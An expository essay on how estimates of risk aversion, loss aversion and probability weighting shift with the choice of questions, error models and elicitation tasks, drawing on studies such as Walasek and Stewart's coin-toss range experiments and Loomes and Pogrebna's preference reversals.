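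The experiments with mostly small prizes skewed the questions on purpose, but the result for random draws means that chance differences in the questions can also change the curve. For the invented woman, a draw that happened to contain more long shots would give a higher α. Very large draws would resemble one another and so give similar values of α, but those values would still depend on the mix of questions in the master set.

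### Wrong on average, or just imprecise

Estimates from two small question sets can also differ because neither set contains enough information. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022, *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*) measured this imprecision separately with parameter recovery tests, where the fitted model is correct because it also generated the choices. The model combined a power utility curve with exponent α and a logit choice rule with consistency parameter θ, which plays the same role as γ in Luce's rule.

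They give an example with two questions from a set that several earlier studies had used. In one, the options are a 63% chance of 41 (otherwise 18) and a 98% chance of 56 (otherwise 8). In the other, they are a 24% chance of 47 (otherwise 27) and an 88% chance of 45 (otherwise 29). A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.12 chooses the second option 74% of the time in the first question and 63% in the other. A risk seeker with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.0188 chooses it at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point. No realistic amount of data from these questions would be enough to tell the two people apart, even though two questions should in principle determine two parameters. The second option is so much better in both questions that risk-averse and risk-seeking people both tend to prefer it.

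The two parameters can also compensate for each other. A higher α increases the differences between expected utilities, and a lower θ reduces the effect of those differences on choices. In the simulations, the estimates of α and θ had a correlation of about −0.7.

Olschewski and his co-authors compared three ways of choosing 60 questions. The first was to choose them at random. The second was to use the published set from the example, whose designer had excluded pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The third was to accept a pair only if the preferred gamble changed somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8, so that every answer would give information about curvature. They simulated each set 10,000 times for a risk-averse person and 10,000 times for a risk-seeking one.

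| Question set | Middle 95% of estimates when α is 0.8 | Average error in α | Average overestimate of θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.24 to 2.33 | 46% | over 400% |
| Published set | 0.40 to 1.28 | 21% | over 100% |
| Preference changes in every pair | 0.56 to 1.07 | 12% | about 40% |

With random questions, about 35% of the fits classified a risk-averse person as risk-seeking or the reverse. Even the best set needed 180 questions to bring the expected error in α down to about 5%, and the other two sets could not reach that level with any realistic number. Many studies have estimated individual curves from 10 to 20 choices. For a given number of answers, asking different questions worked at least as well as repeating the same ones, even for measuring consistency.

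The team also tried rescaling the utilities before applying the choice rule, so that a change in α would no longer stretch the differences between them. All four methods greatly improved the estimates of θ, but none reliably improved α. One method, which sets the lowest expected utility in the question set to 0 and the highest to 1, raised the error in α from 12% to 26% on the best question set. Because this scale is set by the questions, the estimates also depend on which questions are asked, which is a drawback for predicting choices elsewhere.

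As the number of simulated answers rose to 900, the errors in both parameters shrank towards zero. The invented woman's errors would not shrink this way, even though she answers without noise and her three questions are informative in Olschewski and colleagues' sense, meaning that people with different exponents would answer them differently. Better questions reduce imprecision, but the fitted exponents will still be inconsistent if the model is wrong.

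### Predicting more gambles from more cautious people

A choice rule can cause trouble even when the utility curve has the right form. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. They describe risk aversion by ω, which equals 1 − α, and write the power curve as

u(x) = x^(1−ω) / (1 − ω).

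Dividing by 1 − ω keeps the curve rising when ω is above 1, and the utility function becomes a logarithm when ω is exactly 1. A person prefers the gamble if her ω is below 0.19 and the sure $5 if it is higher. The more risk averse she is, the less often the model should predict that she gambles.

Under the standard logit rule, the predicted share of gambles falls to 22% at ω = 0.75 and then rises again, to 33% at ω = 2 and 43% at ω = 4. As ω grows, the formula brings the utilities of all but the smallest sums closer together, and the difference between the two options shrinks towards zero. The logit rule treats a small difference as near indifference, so it predicts choices closer to 50–50, even though an extremely cautious person cares a great deal about avoiding the $1.

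Two people with very different values of ω can therefore choose the gamble equally often. Someone who takes it 33% of the time could have an ω of 2 or of about 0.32. The fit also can't produce an estimate above 0.75 from this question, however high the share of safe choices.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that if a model adds independent errors to the utilities of a power or exponential curve, the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is plainly better. Multiplying the prizes makes the reversal worse for power curves because it moves the turning point down towards the level at which the person is indifferent between the options. They also calculated the turning points for 36 pairs from a well-known experiment. In 22 of these pairs, the turning point was below 0.66, the average ω estimated from the data using the standard model.

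The economist Nathaniel Wilcox had earlier found the reversal in a narrower class of gambles and proposed a remedy called contextual utility. It divides the difference between the two expected utilities by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst prizes in that menu. In the example, this sets the utility of $1 to 0 and that of $60 to 1. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.1 at every ω, while the utility of the sure $5 rises from 0.28 at ω = 0.75 to 0.81 at ω = 2 and 0.99 at ω = 4. The model now predicts that people will choose the gamble less often as ω rises.

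Contextual utility also makes errors larger in menus with a wider range of prizes. Alempaki and colleagues reproduced the effect of skewed question sets with similar errors, so adopting contextual utility may remove some of the differences between sets too. But according to Apesteguia and Ballester, it does not prevent the reversal for gambles that involve more than three possible outcomes.

They recommend putting the randomness into the person's risk aversion instead. In a random parameter model, her ω varies from one choice to the next, and she takes the gamble whenever it falls below 0.19. The higher her average ω, the less often this happens. When they applied both models to the choices of the 253 people in the experiment, the average ω was 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with the random parameter model. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87,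 respectively. Both models were applied to the same choices and assumed expected utility with a power curve, so the estimates differed only because of the assumption about error.

### Noise in preferences and noise in responses

Random parameter models in which only risk aversion varies can't explain why people occasionally choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, since no level of risk aversion favours such a gamble. Models with errors only in the response predict these choices much more often than people make them. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, argue that people have both kinds of noise, because people's preferences fluctuate with mood and attention and they also make slips when acting on them.

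Random variation in preferences and random errors in choice can each be unbiased and still distort choices in combination. Bhatia and Loomes describe a person who chooses between $5 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. Her α averages 0.9 and is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. She prefers the sure $5 when α is below 1, which happens about 60% of the time. But with logit errors added, she takes the gamble 53% of the time.

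This happens because the two options differ more in expected utility when she is feeling adventurous. At α = 1.4, the gamble's expected utility exceeds that of the sure sum by about 3.0, and she takes it 95% of the time. At α = 0.4, the sure sum's utility is higher by only about 0.65, so she chooses against her preference more often, gambling 34% of the time.

To see how this affects fitted curves, they simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model that allowed only for response errors. The model underestimated risk aversion in strongly risk-averse people and classified people who were risk neutral or slightly risk seeking as risk averse. A model that included both kinds of noise recovered the exponents accurately, so the bias came from misspecification and not from a lack of identification.

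Noise can also look like probability weighting. Bhatia and Loomes simulated a person who values money linearly and on average takes probabilities at face value, but whose weighting fluctuates from choice to choice. More than half the time, she prefers a 1% chance of $10 to a sure 10 cents, and a sure $9.90 to a 99% chance of $10. She also shows the common ratio effect. When they fitted a model without preference noise to her choices, they got a weighting function that overweights small probabilities.

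So a real person whose α changes from one probability to another may weight probabilities unevenly, as the invented woman does, or may have fluctuating preferences that centre on expected value. The two explanations call for different changes to the model. Bhatia and Loomes concede that researchers can't yet tell from choices alone which kind of noise produced them.

Fluctuating preferences can also distort comparisons between people. Suppose a man takes the 50% chance of $10 in 53% of his choices and a woman takes it in 47% of hers. He looks more willing to take risks, but if his preferences fluctuate as in the example above and hers do not, he is more risk averse, with an average α of about 0.9 compared with about 0.95 for her. Bhatia and Loomes say this could change the size, and occasionally the direction, of some of the many published differences between men and women or between experimental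 conditions. They do not claim that it overturns these differences as a whole.

### Estimating people together

Most researchers still fit curves despite these criticisms. One response is to design better questions and estimate everyone's parameters jointly. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, gave 143 students 100 choices between a sure sum and a gamble, involving gains, losses or both. They selected questions that people with different preferences would probably answer differently, and avoided those whose answers they could predict from the others. By this standard, up to 40% of the gamble pairs in one earlier study were redundant.

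Such a design makes the estimates more precise if the assumed theory is right. But a question that is redundant under the theory can still help test it. Under expected utility with a power curve, the hypothetical woman's answer about the 50% chance makes the questions about 10% and 90% redundant, yet her answers to those questions reveal the error.

A hierarchical model gives each person her own parameters but assumes that they all come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. If someone's answers are compatible with a wide range of exponents, the fit moves her estimate towards those of the group. This helps with the imprecision that Olschewski's team described, but not if the model is wrong in the same way for everyone, because the group's average is then wrong too. A common distribution across people also does not by itself allow one person's preferences to fluctuate,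 although Bhatia and Loomes suggest that researchers could use the same statistical structure for that.

Balcombe and Fraser began with standard prospect theory and made it more flexible in three steps. They first let the value function bend differently near zero, so that the model could describe people who enjoy small gambles but avoid large ones. Then they allowed for a bias towards or against guaranteed amounts, and finally for a bias related to the number of prizes in a gamble.

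The exponent for losses was 1.13 in the standard model, which means each extra pound lost hurts more than the one before. This contradicts prospect theory, whose value function flattens out for larger losses. The exponent fell to 1.08 with the first addition and 0.99 with the second, then barely changed with the third, at about 0.98. The students had often accepted sure losses. In the standard model, this is explained by the shape of their utility curve. In the richer models, it is explained by a tolerance for sure losses, which feel about 12 to 15% less bad than their size implies.

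The statistical evidence favours allowing for the bias about sure sums. On a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, allowing for this bias improved the score by about four standard errors, compared with about two for the more flexible value function and less than one for the bias related to the number of prizes. But every menu contained a sure sum, so separating a bias about sure losses from the curvature of the value function depends heavily on the assumed formulas. The added flexibility also did not remove a conflict with earlier work. In all four models, the students gave too little weight to small chances of large losses, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had found that people give them too much.

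### Freer curves and unfamiliar questions

Another approach is to drop the formula for utility. Lee, Glaze and colleagues fit a spline, a smooth, rising curve made of joined segments, which can take almost any shape needed to fit the choices. This removes errors that come from assuming, say, a power curve.

Such a curve would fit all three of the invented woman's answers. If the utility of £100 is 1, expected utility gives those answers when the utility of £18.60 is 0.1, that of £42.10 is 0.5 and that of £71.20 is 0.9. A smooth S-shaped curve can pass through these points, so the fit would give no sign that her true utility is a straight line.

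The researcher could discover the error by asking her to value a 50% chance of £42.10. On the S-shaped curve, this gamble has a utility of 0.25 and £18.60 has a utility of only 0.1, so the gamble's certainty equivalent must be more than £18.60. But she says £17.70. No rising utility curve alone can fit all four answers, but a straight line combined with the correct weighting function fits them exactly.

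The researcher gets this warning only by varying the prize. Testing a model on held-out questions (those left out of the fit) is a common safeguard, but many studies choose them at random from the original set. These questions tend to have the same mix of prizes and probabilities as the rest, so a biased curve may predict them fairly well. A different kind of question is a harder test. For example, the exponent of 0.94 from her answers about the 10% and 50% chances implies that she would value a 90% chance of £100 at about £89, which is £18 too high.

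*Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) reports that models of choices between described gambles generalized poorly from one session to another, even with the same participants, while models of choices in which people learned the odds from experience generalized quite well. The study also compared 16 influential models of risky choice and found it very difficult to improve on simple expected utility when predicting aggregate measures of choices between described gambles. A more complicated model may therefore fit one session's answers better without predicting the next session's any better.

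Held-out tests can reveal a problem but not its cause. A prediction may fail because of the utility curve, the weighting function, the choice rule or a real change in preferences between sessions. A successful prediction shows that the model works for that kind of question, but several models with different utility curves may pass the same test.

Kobayashi and Lucia (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, aimed to estimate a set of utility functions for each person instead of one. For the invented woman, a set containing every exponent that fits at least one of her three answers would range from 0.31 to 1.37. That range includes her true exponent of 1, but it is too wide to show whether she likes or dislikes risk.

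## Loss aversion measured with coin-toss bets

Researchers have also raised and lowered people's estimated loss aversion, the λ of prospect theory, by changing the bets they offered. Someone who doesn't care whether she plays a coin toss that wins her $20 on heads and loses her $10 on tails gives a $10 loss the same weight as a $20 gain, so her λ is 2. In the accept-or-reject task, a researcher offers a person coin tosses with different gains and losses, and she says whether she would play each one. Most experiments use 64 to 256 bets. The task is quick and easy to explain, so it suits people in a brain scanner.

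To get from the answers to λ, researchers usually assume that the person values money linearly and gives both sides of the coin the same weight w. The value of accepting a bet is then

V = w × gain − w × λ × loss,

and the value of rejecting it is 0. Under a logit choice rule, the log odds of accepting (the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) are

bias + θ × V = bias + θw × gain − θwλ × loss.

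Here θ is the consistency of the person's choices, and the bias is her general tendency to accept or reject bets whatever the amounts. This has the same form as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers:

log odds = b₀ + b₁ × gain + b₂ × loss.

So b₁ = θw and b₂ = −θwλ, and dividing one by the other removes both θ and w:

λ = −b₂ / b₁.

If the regression coefficients are 0.3 for gains and −0.6 for losses, λ is 2. With no bias, a person with these coefficients has a 50% chance of accepting a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $10. With a bias of −1, the chance falls to 27%, although λ is still 2.

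The model can allow for curved value functions, but λ then has a clear meaning only if gains and losses have the same exponent. Suppose the exponents are 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses. The same choices then give a λ of 2 if the researcher counts in dollars and a λ of 0.8 if he counts in cents.

### Changing the ranges

In 2007 Tom and three colleagues offered people coin-toss bets with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and found a median λ of 1.93. Walasek and Stewart (2014) pointed out in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* that decision by sampling, the theory that people value a sum by its rank, predicts this result from the ranges alone. A $10 loss and a $20 gain are each halfway up their range, so they should feel equally large.

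They tested this with four groups, one for each combination of gain range and loss range. Each range was either $6 to $20 or $12 to $40. Each range contained eight amounts, and pairing every gain with every loss gave 64 bets. They analysed data from 323 online workers in the first experiment and 382 in the repeat, all with hypothetical bets. A laboratory version with 82 people used three of the four combinations and 256 bets, with real money at a tenth of the stated amounts.

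| Largest gain | Largest loss | λ predicted from ranks | Median λ, online | Median λ, online repeat | Median λ, laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | $20 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not tested |
| $40 | $40 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion was clear when gains covered the wider range and nearly vanished when the ranges were equal. The evidence for a reversal (λ below 1) is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for λ was wholly below 1 only in the online repeat (0.75 to 0.87), and it reached 1.00 in the other two experiments. A further online experiment made one range three times as wide as the other. The median λ was 2.28 with gains up to $60 and losses up to $20. With the ranges swapped it was 1.01, whereas the prediction based on ranks was about a third.

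Walasek and Stewart suggested that the sums people remember from everyday life raise λ in every group, because small payments out of bank accounts are more common than small payments in, so a given sum ranks higher among losses than among gains. They also thought that people facing so many bad bets might have rejected most of them or changed strategy.

Later range experiments found a similar asymmetry. In *Losing my loss aversion*, most participants showed loss aversion when gains covered the wider range, and a smaller majority showed reverse loss aversion when losses did. According to the same paper, loss aversion weakened but did not reverse when Walasek and Stewart, in *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, skewed the amounts towards small or large values instead of varying the range.

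### Groups that answered different bets

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that the groups' estimates of λ came from different bets. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means measuring every group in the same way. Without it, a difference in λ may come from how the ranges affected people or from the bets used to estimate λ.

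An early version of their paper, which André (2019) summarized in his list of manuscripts, argued that diminishing sensitivity alone could produce the apparent changes. For example, a woman with no loss aversion might value a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −√x. Each extra dollar of loss between $6 and $20 then lowers the value by 0.144 on average, while each extra dollar of gain between $12 and $40 raises it by only 0.102. If her choices are noisy enough for all the bets to influence the fit about equally, a straight-line model gives her a λ of about 1.41, because it treats the curvature of her value function as loss aversion. Swapping the two ranges gives 0.71, and equal ranges give 1.

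The pattern is the same as in the experiments, but its size depends on the curvature. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 instead of the square root, the woman's λ would be 1.09 in the group with the wider range of gains, well below the 1.79 that Walasek and Stewart found. Diminishing sensitivity of ordinary strength would therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the groups. But other departures from the fitted model can produce the same pattern. André and de Langhe simulated three models in which loss aversion seemed to disappear and reverse, even though the range did not affect how the simulated people valued money.

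They then reanalysed the original data using only the bets that every group had answered, and the differences in λ disappeared. This comparison uses few bets, however. In the online experiments, the two lists of amounts have only $12, $16 and $20 in common, so the groups share nine of their 64 bets. In the laboratory, they share 36 of 256. In the experiment with amounts up to $60, the lists have only $18 in common, so the groups share one bet, which is too few to estimate λ.

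### Same bets, different acceptance rates

In *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) conceded that comparing λ between groups with different bets had been a mistake, and agreed that λ did not differ on the shared bets. But they found that the groups had accepted those shared bets at very different rates. People accepted them least often when gains covered the wider range and most often when losses did.

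This comparison doesn't rely on a model, so a wrong value function cannot have caused the difference. The range changed what people chose here, whereas with the skewed sets of prizes, people's choices on identical questions barely differed between groups. Walasek and colleagues argued that only a theory in which people compare a bet's amounts with others they have seen can explain this, and that none of the three models André and de Langhe had simulated does so.

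The acceptance rates fit the predictions of decision by sampling. In the group with gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, a $16 gain is among the smallest gains and a $16 loss is among the largest losses, so the theory predicts that people will reject a bet that combines them. It predicts that they will accept the same bet if the ranges are swapped and be indifferent if the ranges are equal.

But a simpler habit would produce the same pattern. A reviewer of the original study had suggested that people might just accept about half the bets. If they accept the half that pays best on average, the group with the larger gains would reject the bet to win or lose $16, because 55 of the other 63 bets pay more on average. The group with the larger losses would accept it, because 55 of the other 63 pay less. With equal ranges, the bet falls in the middle. Walasek and Stewart had answered the reviewer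 by showing that such a habit affects the bias in the regression but not λ. That answer does not work for acceptance rates, which depend on both.

Walasek and colleagues acknowledged that acceptance rates cannot show whether the ranges changed people's loss aversion or their general willingness to bet. André and de Langhe had proposed distinguishing the two by how rejections change with the stakes. A loss-averse person dislikes a bet to win or lose $20 more than a bet to win or lose $12, so her rejections should increase with the stakes, whereas a general reluctance to bet applies equally to both. On the shared bets, rejections rose with the stakes at similar rates in the different groups. This suggests that the ranges changed people's general willingness to bet rather than their loss aversion, but with so few shared bets, the test may have missed a difference.

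In their rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory with Data*, André and de Langhe wrote that researchers should look for data that only their theory predicts, not ignore data that contradict it, and fix flawed experiments. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* reports their argument that a theory must also explain which of the shared bets people accept within each group, and that decision by sampling does not. André and de Langhe concluded that the reply had added nothing new about the origin or stability of loss aversion. The two sides agree about λ on the shared bets but disagree about how to interpret the acceptance rates.

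Walasek and colleagues also doubted that much can be concluded from an unchanged λ, because estimates of λ are so unreliable. They took a large set of choices between gambles from an earlier study, split it at random, and estimated each person's λ separately from each half. People in the middle of the ranking on one half could be among the most or the least loss averse on the other. Random variation in the answers explained some of this, but the difference in questions between the halves contributed more. They attributed this to misspecification, as earlier work had done for risk aversion.

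### A line that tilts easily

λ can be hard to estimate even when the model is right. In 2020 Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, ran a parameter recovery test with 100 bets, which paired every gain from $2 to $20 with every loss from $2 to $20, in steps of $2. When the true λ was 2.25, 30% of the estimates fell below 1.99 and another 30% above 2.62.

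The reason is easiest to see on a graph with gains on the horizontal axis and losses on the vertical axis. A person is indifferent when her log odds of accepting are zero, which gives a straight line:

loss = bias / (θwλ) + gain / λ.

She tends to accept the bets below this line and reject those above it. The slope is 1/λ, and the bias moves the line up or down.

Suppose a woman answers these 100 bets as shown in the second row of the table. The third row shows her answers if she changes her mind about two bets, rejecting a chance to win $4 or lose $2 and accepting a chance to win $18 or lose $10.

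| Gain | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $10 | $12 | $14 | $16 | $18 | $20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest loss she accepts | none | $2 | $2 | $4 | $4 | $6 | $6 | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| After two changes | none | none | $2 | $4 | $4 | $6 | $6 | $8 | $10 | $10 |

Her first set of answers fits any λ between 1.75 and 2.25, because a line for any λ in that range can separate the accepted bets from the rejected ones. After the two changes, λ must lie between 1.5 and 1.75. The changes are at opposite ends of the line, so they tilt it around its middle. The new line is steeper and starts lower, which in the model means less loss aversion and more reluctance to bet. This is why errors in λ and in the bias were strongly correlated in the simulations.

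She accepts 25 bets in both cases. When the gains and losses are evenly spread, the share of bets a person accepts corresponds to the area under her line, and tilting the line around its middle hardly changes that area. The simulations recovered this area almost perfectly.

Dropping the bias from the model would force the line through the point where gain and loss are both zero, leaving only λ to estimate. But when Walasek and Stewart tried this on the data from their range experiments, the fit became significantly worse for between about 15% and 48% of participants, depending on the experiment. The format of the question may create some of the bias. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev (2013) list presenting the safe option as the status quo among the features that make people look loss averse. People are much more likely to take a bet when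 asked to choose between it and a sure $0 than when asked to accept or reject it.

Estimates of λ become more precise when people answer more bets. For simulated people with a true λ of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 with 64 bets and 0.07 with 640. Walasek and Stewart still call this recovery poor. But the errors shrink at about the rate expected of random noise, so the problem is imprecision, not a lack of identification. None of the 15 earlier studies they list used as many as 640 bets. Adding bets near the ends of the line, where answers are most informative about its slope, should also help. But choosing these bets separately for each person would again mean measuring people with different bets, which André and de Langhe objected to.

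### Groups, individuals and customers

This imprecision affects averages much less. With 50 simulated people and 64 bets each, the standard error of the average λ was only about 0.02. Comparisons between individuals are far less reliable. Tom and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.85 among 16 participants between λ and a measure of loss aversion in the brain. Walasek and Stewart simulated samples of 15 to 35 people in which the true correlation was 0.65. When they replaced each true λ with an estimate from the task, the median correlation was 0.10, and the correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.73 to 0.77.

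For an individual, they recommend counting accepted bets rather than estimating λ. The count is reliable, but it depends on the ranges of gains and losses offered. A person with a λ of 2 and no bias accepts about 25% of bets when gains and losses are both spread evenly between $0 and $20. That rises to 50% if the gains go up to $40 instead, and falls to 12.5% if only the losses do. Two people's counts are therefore comparable only if both were offered the same bets.

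Pooling many studies, as Brown, Imai and colleagues did in a meta-analysis of λ, also reduces random error. But if most experiments offer larger gains than losses, as Tom and colleagues did, that choice can still bias the pooled average. Among the 15 studies that Walasek and Stewart list, the reported averages of λ range from 1.15 to 2.37, and some of that spread may come from the bets.

Other methods try to separate loss aversion from the parts of prospect theory that can be mistaken for it. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2023) controlled for the curvature of the value function and probability weighting, and found a λ of 1.25 to 1.45. This is well below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but losses still count for more than gains.

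Companies may find individual estimates useful even if they are imprecise. *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) measured loss aversion in 582 people with real rewards and used machine learning to predict it for other visitors to an online fashion shop from their digital traces. In an experiment with about 500,000 visitors, revenue rose when the shop used these predictions to decide who saw a discount message framed as a loss. This targeting also worked better than causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates directly from past responses who will react to a message. The shop needs only a score that predicts how customers will respond, so the score could work even if it mixed loss aversion with a general reluctance to bet.

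## Price lists, paired choices and stated prices

Researchers can also keep the gambles the same and change how people answer. People might choose between two gambles, name a price for each, or compare one gamble with a list of sums of money. Expected utility and prospect theory both assume procedure invariance, meaning that a person ranks the gambles in the same order whichever way she answers. If that holds, a utility curve estimated from her prices should also predict her choices.

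### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose people can choose between a safer bet, with an 80% chance of winning £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of winning £50. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, known as preference reversal, in 1971. A substantial share of their participants showed it, and very few showed the opposite pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to fade with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments, and later researchers have easily reproduced it.

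No utility curve can explain the reversal, with or without a probability weighting function, because either way each bet has a single value. A person who prefers the safer bet should also find it worth a larger sure sum. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Loomes and Pogrebna point out that governments that rank environmental projects by what people say they would pay may fund projects that the same people would not choose.

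One possible explanation is that preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the long shot to a sure £9, the sure £9 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. She would then price the long shot above £9 and the safer bet below it, and all her answers would accurately reflect her preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic instead suggested that people asked to name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a £50 prize more than that of a bet with a £12 prize.

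Random choice could also play a part, because noise does not always cancel out. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are, on average, indifferent between the two bets and between each bet and the same sure sum, but whose choices about the long shot vary more. When the sure sum is somewhat larger, each person takes the long shot over it 27% of the time, but the safer bet only 7% of the time. The chance that a person chooses the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%. A standard test would treat this imbalance as evidence of circular preferences, although nobody in the example has them.

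### Values inferred from repeated choices

Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people make each choice several times to allow for noise. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11 four times per sum. The inferred value of a bet is roughly the sum at which the person chooses the bet half the time. They also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying or selling, and the payment rule gave people a reason to state their values accurately.

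With the values inferred from choices, only 13 people usually chose one bet while valuing the other more highly, 12 of them in the familiar direction. With the stated values, 118 people did, 117 of them in the familiar direction. Noise and circular preferences would also have shown up in the inferred values, so they can explain only a small part of the phenomenon. In an experiment with 101 other people and a slightly different pair of bets, reversals were again rare when values were inferred from choices, with ten people reversing, nine of them in the familiar direction.

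Nearly half the sample (85 people) valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet can pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times. Taken literally, this valuation means that such a person prefers the long shot to a sure £12. She presumably also prefers a sure £12 to the safer bet, which is an 80% chance of £12. Yet she never chose the long shot over the safer bet.

The table shows the average values and the exponent α that each average implies under expected utility with a power curve.

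| Bet | Value inferred from choices | Implied α | Stated value | Implied α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | 0.68 | £18.32 | 1.38 |
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | 0.58 | £8.87 | 0.74 |

These people look risk averse when they choose and risk seeking when they value the long shot directly. Probability weighting would change the exponents but could not make the two columns match, because a 25% chance gets the same weight in both.

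The stated values were consistent. People who put a high value on this long shot also tended to put a high value on another one, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the stated and inferred values of the same long shot was only 0.17. People seem to use one process to value bets and another to choose between them, and to apply each fairly consistently. Loomes and Pogrebna treat choices as the baseline only because most decision theories start from them, and they do not claim that either process reveals true preferences.

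### Four tasks, one group of people

Tasks can also give conflicting results when people never name a price. Holzmeister and Stefan (2021), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tasks in random order and paid each student for one of them. The table shows what an error-free person with an exponent of 0.5 would do in each task, and the exponent that best fitted the students' choices.

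| Task | What the person does | Answer if α = 0.5 | Fitted α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb task | Collects up to 100 boxes worth €0.50 each, one of which hides a bomb that destroys all the winnings | Stops at 33 boxes | 0.37 |
| Price list | Chooses between a 50% chance of €15 (otherwise €5) and each of nine sure sums | Takes sure sums of €10 or more | 0.16 |
| List of paired gambles | Chooses between a gamble for €10 or €8 and one for €19.25 or €0.50, as the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100% | Switches to the riskier gamble at 70% | 0.40 |
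| Menu of gambles | Picks one of six options, from a sure €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing | Picks the even chance of €18 or €4.50 | 0.61 |

Each answer fits a range of exponents, so a person with one stable exponent would have overlapping ranges in all six pairs of tasks. The students, excluding 13 who had chosen a plainly worse option, averaged 2.8 overlaps. Simulated people who answered at random averaged 1.3.

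Holzmeister and Stefan also simulated people whose risk aversion fluctuated around a stable personal level. These simulated people were more consistent across tasks than the students were. The simulation that came closest to the students' consistency drew each person's answer in each task independently from the answers students had given in that task. By this measure, a student's answer in one task predicted her answer in another about as well as a different student's answer would have.

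Students who took more risk in one task still tended to take more in the others, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. The count of overlaps is probably too coarse to detect so weak a link. Holzmeister and Stefan review earlier studies in which about 90 such correlations range from −0.33 to 0.86.

Confusion does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more consistent. After each task, the students rated how risky their choice had been, and they gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that people who knowingly take different risks in different tasks should not be called inconsistent. Their preferences may differ between tasks, or the tasks may not measure the same preference, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

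The fitted model may also be wrong. The four tasks differ in their gambles as well as their format. The menu uses only 50% chances, while the bomb task covers the whole range of probabilities. Someone who weights probabilities unevenly could have one utility curve but appear to have a different one in each task, and she would still know how risky her choices were. But prospect theory may not solve this problem. Holzmeister and Stefan cite a 2017 comparison of six tasks, led by Andreas Pedroni, which found no sign that people consistently followed either expected utility or prospect theory across tasks.

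### The same choices, in a list or one at a time

A cleaner comparison presents the rows of a price list as separate questions. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider did this in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking* to test the fourfold pattern, one of prospect theory's best-known predictions. According to the theory, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. People showed this pattern clearly when they answered the questions in lists, but showed a different one when they answered the same questions one at a time.

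Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. They offer an explanation that doesn't require preferences to change. Experimenters usually pay out only one randomly chosen row, so a sure payment in a list is no longer sure.

The common ratio effect shows how this could work. Suppose that one of four rows offers a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, and that the experimenter will pay for only one row, picked at random. Setting the other rows aside, the person is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who would take the sure 3,000 if this were the only question may therefore take the gamble here, with the same preferences and without making a mistake. A researcher who analyses the row as if it were the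 only question would then draw the wrong conclusion about that person's preferences. This problem would not arise under expected utility, because the person would choose the same option in both cases.

### What 812 estimates have in common

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 sets of prospect theory parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They left out loss aversion, which an earlier meta-analysis had covered. They report curvature as 1 − α, and their average for gains corresponds to an α of 0.67, with a 95% credible interval of 0.64 to 0.69.

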